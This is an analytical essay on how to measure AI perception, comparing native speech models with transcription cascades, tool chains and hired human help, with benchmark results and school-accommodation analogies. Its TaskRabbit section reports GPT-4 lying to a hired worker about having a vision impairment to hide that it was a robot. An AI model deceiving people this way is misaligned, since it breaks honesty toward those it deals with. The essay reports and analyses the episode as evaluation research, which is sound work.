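Four of the tasks could be done from the text alone: answering trivia questions, identifying the topic of a news item, judging whether a sentence is positive or negative, and answering common-sense questions. Synthetic voices read these aloud. The voice should matter in the other two tasks, which were naming the emotion in 2,610 lines from the television series *Friends* and detecting sarcasm in 690 television clips.

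Billa measured how often two systems gave the same answer with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A value of 1 means the systems always agree, and 0 means they agree no more than they would by chance. Ultravox and its matched cascade reached 0.93 on news topics, 0.78 on common-sense questions and 0.75 on sentiment. Two cascades with the same language model but better and worse versions of Whisper reached 0.93–0.98, so on news topics Ultravox agreed with its cascade about as much as those two cascades agreed with each other. Ultravox's agreement with the Qwen2.5-7B cascade on common-sense questions was only 0.65, so part of the apparent effect of hearing the question came from using a different language model.

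The systems also made the same mistakes. When Ultravox and its matched cascade both got a news topic wrong, they chose the same wrong topic 96% of the time, against 33% expected by chance. For common-sense questions the figures were 85% and 25%. In 81% of the shared errors on news topics, the transcription was correct, so the fault lay in the reasoning. Exceeding chance is weak evidence that the systems are alike, though, because some of the official answers are debatable. For a story about iTunes selling a charity single, both systems chose business, while the benchmark's answer is science and technology. Many unrelated systems would probably make that mistake too. The stronger evidence is that matched pairs consistently shared more errors than mismatched ones.

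Qwen2-Audio behaved differently. Its agreement with its matched cascade ranged from 0.54 to 0.85 on the text-sufficient tasks, and on sentiment it agreed more with the mismatched cascade than with the matched one. Billa concludes that speech models resemble cascades to different degrees.

The accuracy results were worse for the speech models than one might expect, even for emotion and sarcasm.

| Task | Strong cascade | Ultravox | Qwen2-Audio | Phi-4-Multimodal | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
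|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topic | 85.0% | 83.3% | 80.5% | 81.5% | 83.6% |
| Sentiment | 88.5% | 85.3% | 82.2% | 82.0% | 89.7% |
| Common sense | 79.3% | 70.5% | 62.8% | 61.1% | 80.2% |
| Emotion | 51.8% | 39.8% | 43.6% | 30.2% | 51.9% |
| Sarcasm | 60.0% | 57.7% | 52.8% | 61.0% | 68.1% |

The cascade had no access to tone of voice, but it identified emotions better than all three open models. On sarcasm, only one of the three, Phi-4-Multimodal, beat it, by one point. Agreement between Ultravox and its matched cascade fell to 0.52 on emotion and 0.55 on sarcasm, so the two systems did decide differently on these tasks, but there is no sign in Ultravox's low scores that the differences helped.

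However, the accuracy table uses the strong cascade, so it has the problem that the matched cascades were meant to solve. Ultravox may have lost partly because Llama-3.1-8B is worse than Qwen2.5-7B at inferring emotions from dialogue. Gemini's eight-point lead on sarcasm may likewise come from using the speakers' tone, or just from being better at spotting sarcasm in the words.

### Noise

Billa also mixed the recordings with the babble of several voices. When the babble was as loud as the speaker (0 decibels), the strong cascade lost between 0.5 and 4.2 points on the text-sufficient tasks. The native models lost between 3.9 and 12.7 points on sentiment and common-sense questions. On sentiment, Gemini led the cascade by two points without the babble but trailed it by 5.6 points with it. Billa attributes the cascade's robustness to Whisper, which OpenAI trained on 680,000 hours of varied audio.

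This ranking does not hold everywhere. *Analyzing Error Propagation in Korean Spoken QA with ASR-LLM Cascades* (2026) compared Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, a native model, with Whisper joined to nearly the same language model. The native model did better at every noise level, and its lead was larger under severe noise. The paper tested only one native model and calls the result preliminary. The two studies show no general advantage for transcripts or direct audio, and suggest that the winner under noise depends on the recogniser, the model and perhaps the language.

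### A transcript inside the model

Billa then used a technique called the logit lens to look for a transcript inside two of the native models. A language model processes its input in successive layers and converts the last layer's output into words. The logit lens applies that conversion to earlier layers too, which gives a rough picture of the words the model is forming. In Ultravox, recognisable fragments of the transcript appeared in the later layers. At the last layer Billa examined, 34% of the decoded tokens (words or parts of words) were in the correct transcript. In Qwen2-Audio, the figure peaked at 23%.

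To test whether these fragments were enough to produce Ultravox's answers, Billa gave them to a separate copy of Llama-3.1-8B. On news topics, the copy's answers agreed with Ultravox's at a kappa of 0.94, slightly higher than the ordinary cascade's. A few words such as "football" or "stocks" are enough to identify a topic. But agreement was only 0.25 on common-sense questions and 0.14 on sentiment, where a lost "not" can reverse the answer. The fragments therefore can't account for everything Ultravox does.

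In the last experiment, Billa identified the directions in the models' internal data that best predicted text and erased them while the models ran. Accuracy fell to almost zero on every task in both models. When Billa instead erased the same number of random directions, Ultravox's accuracy fell by only 4.0 points on news topics and 1.5 on sentiment.

Billa concludes that the models need their internal text representations to do the tasks. But the near-zero scores are hard to interpret, because a model that had lost all information about a sentence could still get about half of the sentiment items right by guessing. The erasure also continued while the models were writing their answers, so it may have stopped them from producing any usable answer, whether or not they had understood the recording. The logit lens gives more direct evidence of an internal transcript, though the transcript is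 patchy.

The models also retained information about loudness and, less precisely, pitch up to the last layers examined, but erasing this information lowered Ultravox's scores by only 3.1 points on emotion and 4.0 on sarcasm. Billa infers that the model keeps information about the voice but hardly uses it, and attributes this to its training rather than its design.

These results complicate the contrast between "really hearing" a recording and "using a transcript". A native model may turn speech into something like text internally and ignore most of the other sound, while an agent with a pitch tracker may use more of the sound than the native model does. Where the conversion to text happens and whether anything besides the words affects the answer are separate questions. A cascade converts speech to text outside the language model, and Ultravox seems to do much of the conversion inside it,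 but both can succeed with the words alone when the task requires nothing else.

The finding means that a high score on spoken trivia is no evidence that a system understands tone, whichever kind of system earned it. An evaluator could test for that by presenting the same sentence in a sincere and a sarcastic voice and checking whether the answer changes correctly. The finding doesn't show that the native model didn't hear the speech, since people often remember what somebody said without remembering how it sounded.

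### Tests of newer models

Several tests that include newer models than Billa's replace sound or pictures with text. In *UNO-Bench*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025) used multiple-choice questions, 98% of which require information from sound and from pictures or video. They replaced the pictures with captions and, separately, the sound with transcripts of speech and written descriptions of other sounds.

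| Model | No pictures | Captions for pictures | No sound | Text for sound | Original pictures and sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 40.3% | 65.1% | 33.7% | 64.7% | 70.9% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 26.4% | 51.5% | 21.2% | 54.1% | 54.3% |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 28.0% | 45.0% | 23.2% | 48.8% | 44.9% |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B | 22.1% | 42.6% | 24.9% | 42.3% | 42.1% |

Captions gave Gemini-2.5-Pro 81% of the improvement that pictures did (24.8 of 30.6 points), and text gave it 83% of the improvement that sound did (31.0 of 37.2 points). So a model can answer some items that require information from a picture without seeing the picture. The other models did about as well with text as with the original sound, and Gemini-2.0-Flash did four points better with text.

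The text in this experiment was unusually good. Gemini-2.5-Pro wrote the captions, so a weaker model that read them was relying on Gemini's stronger vision. People wrote most of the transcripts and sound descriptions, which should contain fewer errors than an automatic recogniser's output. The results suggest what a tool chain could achieve with excellent converters, and an ordinary chain would probably score lower.

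On speech items, Gemini-2.5-Pro scored 72.2% with the recordings and 66.0% with transcripts. Chen and colleagues take this as evidence that the model uses tone and emotion. That is plausible, but the recordings also contain timing and differences between speakers, which the experiment doesn't separate from tone.

López and colleagues tested a real cascade on their benchmark ESCUCHA, which has 1,000 questions about 162.9 hours of YouTube recordings, ranging from a few seconds to 85 minutes. The cascade, which passed Whisper's transcripts to the small language model Qwen3-4B, scored 60.0%. The best native model, Qwen3-Omni-30B, scored 74.4%, but the other five native models scored between 49% and 53%. A trained person scored 90.1%. Without any audio or transcript, Qwen3-4B scored 41.0%, compared with the 23.1% expected from random guessing.

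The transcripts added 19 points to Qwen3-4B's score, a gain that can be attributed to them because the language model was the same in both conditions. The cascade scored 14.4 points below the native model, Qwen3-Omni-30B, but part of that gap may come from the native model's much larger language model rather than from information lost in transcription.

We also can't work out from the 60% how many items could be answered from the transcripts alone. Suppose Qwen3-4B keeps its 41% accuracy on items where the transcript is insufficient. If it answers 95% of the others correctly, the transcripts were sufficient for 35% of items (19 ÷ 54). If it answers only 70% of them correctly, the share is 66% (19 ÷ 29). To choose between these estimates, an evaluator would need a separate check, such as having people answer from accurate transcripts.

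Newer native models do much better than Billa's on at least one test of emotion. *AU-Harness* (Nguyen, Surapaneni and colleagues, 2025) reports scores of 92.7 for Gemini-2.5-Flash and 85.8 for Qwen2.5-Omni-7B on a dataset of emotional speech. A cascade of two OpenAI models scored 30.2, and one of Whisper and GPT-oss-20B scored 1.9. The large gap suggests that these native models use the voice. However, the cascades contained different language models, and 1.9 is so low that the second cascade may have refused to answer or used the wrong format.

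The same researchers found a task on which transcription helped a native model. Qwen3-Omni-30B solved 77.3% of a set of arithmetic problems given as text but only 46.4% when they were given as audio. It solved 72.0% when it worked from its own transcripts of the audio and 77.8% when it worked from Whisper's. The recordings must have contained the necessary information, since transcripts made from them were enough, so the model evidently had trouble reasoning directly from sound. A cascade can thus beat a native model on a text-sufficient task, even though conversion to text can only remove information.

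Results on longer tasks are mixed. *Omni-Workspace* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 380 research tasks, each with a folder of recordings, videos, images or documents. The best native agent, based on Gemini 3.5 Flash, scored 65.9 out of 100. The best agent that relied on tools for sound, based on Qwen3.7-Plus, scored 64.8. The Qwen agent took images and video frames directly, so tools converted only the sound. Another Qwen model judged part of the work, which may have slightly favoured the Qwen agent.

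In Wang and colleagues' comparison, native agents did better than agents with tools on tasks about music, background noise and the quality of a voice. On tasks about who said what, agents with speech recognition and additional audio tools did about as well as native ones. Qwen3.6-Plus scored 13.4 points lower on the speaker tasks and 4.4 points lower on the non-speech tasks when the additional tools were removed and it had only transcription. The questions an agent without hearing can answer therefore depend a good deal on which audio tools the evaluator installs.

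### What conversion costs

Even when a suitable converter exists, the agent has to find it, get it to run and interpret its output. *MMTB* (Heo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measured how much these steps hinder agents, using 105 practical tasks with audio and video files, such as merging several recordings into one edited clip. Agents had ten minutes per task and could use transcription, text readers and their own scripts. An agent based on Gemini-3.1-Pro completed 12.4% of the tasks with text input only. The same model completed 37.1% in a closely related harness that let it take in images, audio and video directly and still use the command-line tools.

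The time limit probably widened this gap. The text-only agent ran for an average of 538 of the 600 seconds allowed, and the researchers did not test a longer limit. They had also removed tasks that were easy for baseline agents. If those agents converted images and sound to text, removing the easy tasks would have left fewer that suit tool chains.

Converting files was often expensive, even when it worked. Heo and colleagues compared costs on tasks completed by both an agent with full access and an agent with some inputs missing, which had to convert files. Depending on which inputs were missing, the second agent cost 1.6 to 7.7 times as much on average, and in one case 42 times as much. These figures exclude failed attempts.

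Tool chains can do better when the evidence is easy to express as text or numbers. OpenAI's Codex CLI, a command-line agent running GPT-5.2, could take images but not sound or video. It completed six tasks that the full-access agent failed, and these tended to be tasks where command-line tools could extract the necessary information. The full-access agent completed 28 tasks that Codex CLI failed. The two agents used different language models, so perception explains only part of that difference.

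*OmniGAIA* (2026) also found that the effect of perception tools depends on the model and the task. Replacing Gemini-3-Flash's native input with these tools lowered its average score. For the weaker Qwen-3-Omni, the tools helped on easy and medium tasks but not on hard ones.

In MMTB's logs, timeouts while installing or running tools accounted for 39% of Codex CLI's failures, so many of its scores of zero resemble those of the dog-counting agents. The full-access agent had the relevant evidence but drew the wrong conclusion from it in 47% of its failures.

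## Whose ability is measured when the agent pays a person?

An agent that has no suitable program for a picture or recording can pay a person to look or listen instead. Hired help is work by a person whom the agent contacts and pays during the test. Unlike an object detector, a hired worker can ask what the agent wants, correct a badly written request or do steps that the agent never thought of, so it is harder to tell how much the agent contributed to a pass. The best-known case of hired help comes from early tests of GPT-4.

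### The TaskRabbit episode

Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it gave early versions to ARC Evals for testing. Many websites keep programs out with CAPTCHAs, puzzles that usually require the visitor to recognise something in a picture. The model accepted only text, so it couldn't solve them.

ARC Evals' *The TaskRabbit example* reproduces much of the log from one run. The prompt told the model that it could not process images or sound and that it had to hire a person to open an account for it with a CAPTCHA-solving service. It also gave the model a TaskRabbit account, a false name and a debit card with $250 on it. The model wrote the advertisement, offered $20, chose a worker and answered the worker's question about which email address to use. The worker soon reported that the account was ready.

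The model tried to check this, but the login page showed it another CAPTCHA. It planned to delegate the puzzle to another copy of itself, which could not have seen it either. A researcher replaced that step in its reasoning with a new one, which stated that the worker knew how to solve CAPTCHAs. The model then sent the worker a screenshot.

The worker solved that puzzle, the site produced another, and the worker asked whether the customer was a robot. The model reasoned that it should make up an excuse, and replied that it had a vision impairment. The worker then solved the second puzzle, but the model left a five-star review and a 10% tip before submitting the answer, and by then the puzzle had expired. ARC Evals suggest that the delay from involving a person was a plausible cause, and leaving the review and tip must have added to the delay. The researcher did not want to bother the worker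 again and ended the run, so the agent never got into the account it had paid for.

| Part of the job | Who did it |
|---|---|
| Deciding to hire a person | The evaluators, in the prompt |
| Writing the advertisement, choosing the worker and giving instructions | The model |
| Operating the browser and describing its contents in text | A researcher, following the model's commands |
| Realising that the worker could solve the later puzzles | A researcher, in the hint |
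| Looking at the pictures | The worker |
| Inventing the vision impairment | The model |
| Submitting the last answer | The model, too late |

OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* describes the episode in five bullet points. The model messages a worker to get a CAPTCHA solved, the worker asks whether it is a robot, the model reasons that it needs an excuse, it gives one, and "The human then provides the results." Each point is accurate, but the list omits the instruction to hire someone, the researcher at the browser, the hint and the expired answer. A reader could easily conclude that GPT-4 had devised the plan and got past the CAPTCHA. OpenAI did not claim the model was that capable overall, since the same section reports that ARC found it ineffective at replicating on its own.

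The full log makes the episode weaker evidence that the model was resourceful, and the episode never showed that the model could see. The log hardly affects the most famous part, the model's lie about being a robot, because no researcher told it to tell that lie. But this was only one run, and the model was already using a false name that the evaluators had given it.

### Three ways for people to help

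ARC Evals allowed the hint in the TaskRabbit run because it wanted to explore abilities just beyond those of current models. In a later set of tests, which included the dog-counting task, overseers no longer helped agents that got stuck.

The overseers still intervened for other reasons. When a model refused part of a task, they replaced the refusal with a stock phrase such as "I will make a plan to accomplish this task". In one phishing test they did this ten times, for about 6% of the agent's actions. They also worked around faults in the browsing tool. Kinniment and colleagues note that the stock phrases never contained information about the task. A useful test for any intervention is whether it contains such information. The TaskRabbit hint fails this test because it supplied the idea the agent needed at that moment.

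The overseers also generally intercepted messages to outsiders, and sometimes played the recipient. If an agent had tried to hire somebody to count the dogs, an evaluator might have replied as the worker. The help would then have come from an experimenter, which is worth distinguishing from help by a real hired worker. Developers provide another kind of help when they build knowledge of the task into the harness before the test starts.

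| Helper | When the help comes | Who decides that the agent needs it | Where it leaves a trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hired worker | During the run | The agent | The agent's messages and payments |
| Experimenter | During the run | The evaluator | A record of interventions, if the evaluator keeps one |
| Developer | Before the run | The developer | The prompt, the tools and the harness code |

The TaskRabbit run involved all of them, since a developer wrote the prompt. Developer help is the easiest to overlook, because it doesn't appear as an event in the log. An evaluator can't simply ban it, because every agent has a harness that somebody wrote. How much this help matters depends on how closely the harness fits the test. A general-purpose browser helps with thousands of tasks, while a developer who tells the agent to send pictures to a particular website has made the agent's main decision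 for it. Some cases fall in between, as when Kinniment and colleagues mark several of their twelve tasks to show that they had developed the browsing tool on that task or on a component it shared with others.

A rule against "human involvement", such as some bets on AI contain, therefore has to specify which helpers it excludes.

### The forwarding script

Imagine a program of a few lines, with no language model in it, that takes a picture benchmark and sends every item to a contractor. It reports whatever the contractor types. If the contractor is right 90% of the time, the program scores 90%, but nobody would credit it with sight. An agent that also scores 90% by sending every item to the same contractor has added nothing to the score, however well it writes its messages. Only the difference belongs to the agent:

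agent's margin = agent's score with hired help − forwarding script's score with the same help

An agent can earn a margin by knowing when not to ask. Suppose it can take images directly and recognises 60% of the items as ones it can handle, on which it is right 95% of the time. It sends the other 40% to the contractor. If the contractor is still right 90% of the time on those, the agent scores

0.60 × 0.95 + 0.40 × 0.90 = 0.57 + 0.36 = 93%

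The margin is three points, and the agent paid for 40% of the answers instead of all of them. Comparing only the scores leaves out this saving, which may be worth more than the three points.

The margin can also be negative, because an agent may confuse the contractor with poor instructions, copy the reply wrongly or deliver it late. In the TaskRabbit run, a script would have submitted the last answer before doing anything else.

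One objection is that somebody had to write the script, which meant knowing that the test consisted of pictures, finding the contractor and wording the request. An agent that works all this out from an unfamiliar task has done the author's work as well as the script's. The objection is fair, but how much it matters depends on the benchmark. If there are a thousand similar pictures, the author makes one decision and the agent repeats it a thousand times. If every task is different, one fixed script will fail on most of them, and an agent that finds the right help each time will score much higher than the script. The comparison is therefore most informative for uniform benchmarks, and most perception benchmarks are fairly uniform.

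The script also needs the same budget as the agent and access to the same workers. Otherwise the margin may only show that the agent spent more.

### What delegation does test

An agent needs skill to get a correct answer from a person, but not perceptual skill. It has to recognize that it needs help, describe the job clearly enough for a stranger to do it, and decide whether to believe the answer.

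GPT-4 performed unevenly in the TaskRabbit run. The prompt told it what it lacked, and when it later met a CAPTCHA without instructions, it chose a helper with the same limitation. It described the job clearly enough that the worker needed only one clarification. It also recognized that it should test the account rather than trust the worker's word. But it praised and tipped the worker before checking whether the worker's last answer worked.

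Checking is the hardest part for an agent that cannot see, because it can't glance at the picture to confirm that there are six dogs. One method is to slip in pictures whose answers it already knows and drop workers who get them wrong. Another is to ask several workers and take the majority answer. If three workers are each right 90% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the chance that at least two are right is

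0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.729 + 0.243 = 97.2%

The error rate falls from 10% to 2.8%, at three times the cost. An agent can get the same accuracy more cheaply by asking two workers and paying a third only if they disagree. The first two disagree on 18% of yes/no questions (2 × 0.9 × 0.1), so the agent pays an average of 2.18 workers per item.

The calculation fails when workers make the same mistakes. Suppose that in 5% of the pictures a dog is so well hidden that everybody misses it. Each worker is still right 90% of the time overall, and so 94.7% of the time on the other pictures. The majority is then right on 99.2% of those pictures and on none of the hard ones, or 94.2% overall. If all of the errors came from hidden dogs, the majority would be right 90% of the time, and the agent would have tripled its costs without improving its accuracy.

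Workers can give the same wrong answer for reasons other than hidden dogs. They may all paste the picture into the same AI model, or one person may be answering from three accounts. The agent can also cause the error by making an ambiguous request. If it asks for "the number of dogs" when the question concerns only those pulling the sled, three careful workers will agree on the wrong number. Their agreement is then misleading evidence, and an agent that can't see the picture has little chance of finding out why.

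A successful vote adds nothing to the agent's margin over a suitable script, because a script that sends each picture to three people and counts the answers will also score 97.2%. To beat the script, the agent has to do something that depends on the item, such as noticing that a question is ambiguous or that two workers have interpreted it differently.

### How often do agents hire people?

In the TaskRabbit run, the model posed as an ordinary customer. RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026, invites agents to hire people openly. According to The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans*, people list their skills and location, and agents find them through an interface designed for software and pay them in stablecoins, which are cryptocurrencies tied to an ordinary currency. One early listing offered $5 for photographs of things that an AI would find "fascinating or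 confusing". The Decoder thought the site was probably a gimmick.

The most careful count so far comes from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). YeckehZaare (2026), in *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, collected 981 listings on 31 May, all but one of them from RentAHuman. After removing promotional posts, offers of services and listings that asked nobody to do anything, 779 remained. Their requesters carried these labels:

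| Label on the requester | Listings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 676 | 86.8% |
| Agent or bot | 72 | 9.2% |
| Other | 31 | 4.0% |

The labels come from users or the platform, and nobody has verified them. The 72 agent or bot listings came from only 20 display names, so they may represent a few projects. A listing also doesn't mean that anybody did the work, and 404 of the 779 were already cancelled. Two rival sites were nearly empty.

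The listings labelled as an agent's or a bot's more often required action in the physical world (75.0%, compared with 44.7% of those labelled human) and a photograph as proof (56.9%, compared with 35.1%). These differences would be expected if agents were hiring people to go and look at things, but YeckehZaare treats such differences as hypotheses because the labels are doubtful and a few requesters posted many of the listings. All 30 of the agents' research fieldwork listings required physical action, location proof or repeated checks, and these listings accounted for much of the difference.

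Little had changed by October. Pérez Colomé (2026), in *Hire a human*, a report for the newspaper El País, quotes the site's founder, Alexander Liteplo, as saying that humans who run or use agents post most of the listings. One person earned $70 by standing in a Budapest square for two hours with a sign saying that an AI had hired them. The money came from Peter Weiler, a Hungarian artist who wanted to try the site.

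An agent taking a perception test in 2026 could probably find someone to look at a picture for it, but there is little evidence that agents often hire people on their own initiative. That makes it more important to design tests in which agents can ask for human help.

### Measuring whether an agent asks well

*HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark) Do Agents Know When to Ask for Help?* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 300 programming and database tasks. In each task, annotators deliberately removed, blurred or contradicted three to five pieces of essential information, which the researchers call blockers. For example, a question might ask for the number of "quick pit stops" in a motor-racing database without defining "quick". Most blockers become apparent only after the agent starts work. The agent can ask a simulated person questions, and that person supplies the missing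 information if the question concerns a registered blocker and otherwise replies "irrelevant question".

The benchmark scores the questions as well as the finished work. Precision is the share of the agent's questions that were relevant, and recall is the share of blockers that its questions resolved. The combined score is their harmonic mean:

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

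This penalises an agent that asks about everything. An agent that resolves 80% of the blockers but asks 50 questions, only 8% of them relevant, scores 14.5%.

The table gives the results for the database tasks. A model passed a task if at least one of three attempts succeeded.

| Model | Passed with all information supplied | Passed when it had to ask | Blockers resolved | Relevant questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
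| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% |

The best model passed only about one in ten of the programming tasks when it had to ask. Newer models have since been released, so the exact figures may be out of date. The pass rates also exaggerate the problem somewhat, because an agent must resolve every blocker to pass a task. An agent with a 61% chance of resolving each of four independent blockers would resolve all four in only 14% of attempts (0.61⁴). The share of blockers resolved is a better guide to how often a model notices what it lacks, and the two GPT models did badly on that measure. Claude Opus 4.6 had a different weakness, which was that in 45% of one class of its failures, it recognised in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted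 an answer anyway.

A script that only forwards the task to a person would fail HiL-Bench, because the simulated person knows only the missing facts and won't do the task. A pass therefore reflects much of the agent's own ability. However, the simulated person is a language model, Llama-3.3-70B, that looks up prepared answers, and the agent can take those answers as correct. The benchmark tests whether the agent notices a gap and specifies what it needs, but not whether it can check a reply from somebody who may be wrong.

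*HAS-BENCH* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measures what a helper adds by running the same 397 tasks with and without one. The tasks cover customer service, programming, research and bargaining. GPT-4.1 simulates the helper, which can clarify the request, comment on the agent's work, and approve or block its actions. The paper reports the change in the share of tasks passed and a "rescue rate", which is the percentage of the tasks the agent failed alone that it passed with help.

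With the helper as an equal partner, GPT-4.1's pass rate rose by an average of 16.9 points across the six types of task, and its rescue rate was 28.1%. The pass rate of Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model, fell by 0.2 points, and its rescue rate was 0.5%. On programming tasks, the helper took 41% of the steps in Llama's runs, yet Llama's pass rate didn't change. Both agents had the same kind of helper, so the difference reflects what each could do with the help. This comparison complements the forwarding script, which holds the help constant and removes the agent. All five models that Wu and colleagues tested are from 2025 or earlier. GPT-4.1 also judged the results, which is a reason for some caution about its large gain.

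The rescue rate can mislead on its own because it ignores tasks that the agent passes alone but fails with help. On the 31 airline tasks, GPT-4.1 passed five alone and three with help. Its rescue rate was 7.7%, or two of the 26 tasks it had failed alone, so with help it must have failed four of the five it had passed alone.

The results also depended heavily on the helper's personality. Wu and colleagues kept GPT-4.1 as the agent and gave the simulated person three personalities for each type of task, with the same private information and authority. The gap in pass rate between the best and worst personality was under seven points in customer service, but 21.8 points in programming, 33.4 in research and 63.0 in bargaining. A single score for an agent with human help therefore also depends on the particular helper, and a different helper could change the score more than a better model would.

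## Does a pass with tools or hired help honour what the test was meant to measure?

Suppose an agent takes a benchmark of 1,000 photographs and answers 900 questions correctly. Its developer might cite that score in support of any of these claims:

1. This model perceives.
2. This system of model and tools can handle tasks that need perceptual information.
3. An agent with money and internet access can get the result.

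Whether the score supports a claim depends on how the agent got its answers. Each column of the table applies only if the agent got its answers the same way for every picture and a blind control has shown that the answers can't be worked out from the wording alone.

| Claim | Native perception | Tool chain | Hired help |
|---|---|---|---|
| This model perceives | Yes, because the model itself took in the pictures | No, because another program took in the pictures and the model read its output | No, because a person looked at the pictures |
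| This system of model and tools can handle tasks that need perceptual information | Yes, though the tools may have added nothing | Yes, for tasks where the tools keep the information that the question needs | No, because the person is neither the model nor one of its tools |
| An agent with money and internet access can get the result | Yes, and it doesn't need the money | Yes, if such an agent could find or install the same tools | Yes, at the price and speed seen in the test |

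A pass that relies on the agent's own perception supports all three claims, but a pass with hired help supports only the last. Someone who knows the score but not how the agent earned it can therefore rely only on the last claim.

An agent may answer some of the pictures itself and send the rest to a worker. Suppose it answers 600 itself, all correctly, and the worker gets 300 of the other 400 right. The model has then shown that it can handle at least 600 pictures. It might have managed some of the other 400 too, but the evaluator would have to run it without help to find out.

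### Why an assisted pass might count

Most people who use an AI system want a correct answer and don't mind how it was produced. A blind woman might photograph a milk carton and ask an app whether the milk is still good. One app reads the date with a native multimodal model, and another uses separate text-reading software. If both are equally fast and accurate, she has no reason to prefer the first. A benchmark that excluded the second app's answers would leave out information she needs. A third app might send the photograph to a hired worker and be just as accurate, but she would wait longer and a stranger would see her kitchen, and judging the apps by results has to include both of those effects.

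People use tools too, and testers seldom object. *The Extended Mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998) mentions the navigator's slide rule and the pen and paper we use for long multiplication. A radiologist wears glasses and reads scans on a monitor that raises the contrast, so it would be unfair to compare her with an AI system that has to work without any aids.

This argument works best for instruments that leave the judgement to the user. Glasses help a radiologist see a scan clearly, but she still has to decide whether a shadow is a tumour. If she sends the scan to a colleague and copies his report, we would say he read the scan. An object detector can be like the glasses or like the colleague, depending on the question. In the sled example, the agent still had to judge which of the detected dogs were pulling. If the question had just been how many dogs there were, the agent would only have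 had to count the rows in the detector's output.

The strongest reason to count assisted passes is risk assessment. Suppose a website uses picture puzzles to keep out automated accounts. A model solves 5% of them alone, while an agent that can hire people solves 95%. The website's owner has to plan for the 95%, because a fake account does the same damage whether a model or a person solved the puzzle. A safety evaluation that reported only the 5% would understate the risk.

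The assessor still needs to know what the help costs. If a worker charges 50 cents per puzzle and a fake account is worth 10 cents to the attacker, the attacker loses at least 40 cents on each account. The attack is possible, but few attackers would try it until the price fell or the accounts became more valuable.

These are good reasons to care about the second and third claims, but they don't support the first, because the blind woman and the website's owner can both get what they need without knowing whether the model sees.

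### Why it might not

One objection is that the score no longer measures the ability the benchmark is named for. Suppose model A scores 85% on a vision benchmark by itself and model B scores 55%. If both forward every picture to the same contractor, who is right 90% of the time, both score 90%, and the benchmark doesn't show which model is better at vision. If the developers then switch to a contractor who is right 95% of the time, both scores rise by five points although neither model has changed. Someone reading a chart of those scores over the years might mistake better hiring for progress in machine vision.

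The score may also fail to carry over to settings without the helper. Lovett (2023), in *Testing Accommodations for Students with Disabilities*, raises this problem for human test takers, whose results with help may not predict how they will do in a job where the help is missing. For an AI system, the helper might be missing because a robot is underground without a signal, because a caller expects an immediate reply, or because a hospital may not show its scans to outsiders. If an agent is right 90% of the time with its helper and 40% without, and the helper is available for 70% of its work, its overall accuracy is

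0.70 × 90% + 0.30 × 40% = 63% + 12% = 75%

The assisted score of 90% overstates how well the agent will do, but the unaided score of 40% understates it by more. So this objection is a reason to test the agent under the conditions in which people will use it, not to take away tools it will always have.

The objection about credit is harder to answer. If a worker counts the dogs and the agent passes on the number, crediting the model with sight attributes the worker's skill to it. A site manager who never laid a brick deserves credit for managing the construction of a building, but that isn't a reason to hire her as a bricklayer. Similarly, a test of delegation should reward the agent, but recording its success under "vision" would be a mistake.

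### Accommodations and modifications in schools

Examiners have argued about assisted passes for decades, because some students with disabilities can't show what they know under the usual conditions. The main American guidance is the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, which the American Educational Research Association publishes with two other professional bodies. The 2014 edition distinguishes accommodations from modifications. It describes accommodations as "adjustments that do not alter the assessed construct" (quoted in Rodriguez and Thurlow, *Realizing Fairness Through Accessibility for All Test Takers and for Specific Groups*, 2025). The resulting scores should be similar enough in meaning to pool with everyone else's. A modification does change the construct. Barbara Plake, who co-chaired the committee that revised the *Standards*, warned in the briefing *Essential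 Guidance and Key Developments in a New Era of Testing* (2014) that scores from modified tests may not be comparable with ordinary ones.

Lovett distinguishes target skills, which a test is designed to measure, from access skills, which a person needs in order to take it. In an exam on the theory of testing, calculating a margin of error is a target skill, while seeing the page and filling in small circles with a pencil are access skills. Help should make up only for missing access skills.

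A skill that one test is meant to measure may be incidental to another. The Center for Assessment's *A Framework to Support States in the Selection, Documentation, and Use of Test Accommodations* gives the example of a calculator, which changes what a test measures if the test is meant to measure computational skill. If the question is "What is 17 × 24?", a student with a calculator only has to press the right keys. If a physics question asks how far a car goes in 24 seconds at 17 metres per second, she still has to know that distance is speed multiplied by time, and the calculator only helps her avoid arithmetic mistakes.

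Tools for AI systems can be sorted in the same way. If a native multimodal model can't open a photograph's file format, a program that converts the file makes up for a missing access skill on almost any test of vision. A program that describes a diagram in words is an accommodation if the benchmark measures geometrical reasoning, but a modification if it measures the ability to read diagrams. Enlarging part of a picture is like giving a student large print, which is usually harmless but would invalidate an eye test.

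Hired workers can also provide either kind of help. If an agent can see the picture and work out the answer but can't operate the answer form, a worker who types in what it dictates is acting as a scribe, which schools allow as an accommodation. But a worker who counts the dogs in the picture for the agent supplies the skill a vision test is meant to measure.

The analogy with schools is limited because schools have a duty to the student, and nobody owes a model a fair chance. In the United States, disability law requires reasonable accommodations because a student who can't take the exam properly may lose a university place or a career. An evaluator's only reason to allow a model help is that the score will then be more informative about something people want to know.

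That difference also makes it easier to use "flagging", which means marking a score to show that the student took the test with accommodations. Lovett calls this practice problematic. A flag can reveal to a university or an employer that the student has a disability. But noting that an AI system used an object detector harms nobody, so evaluators can flag assisted scores freely.

### What reading a test aloud does to the scores

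Someone who reads a test aloud turns print into speech for a student who struggles with print. A speech recogniser does nearly the reverse, turning speech into text for a language model that can't take in sound. Few people would object to the reader on a history exam, but on a reading exam the reader may be doing part of what the exam measures.

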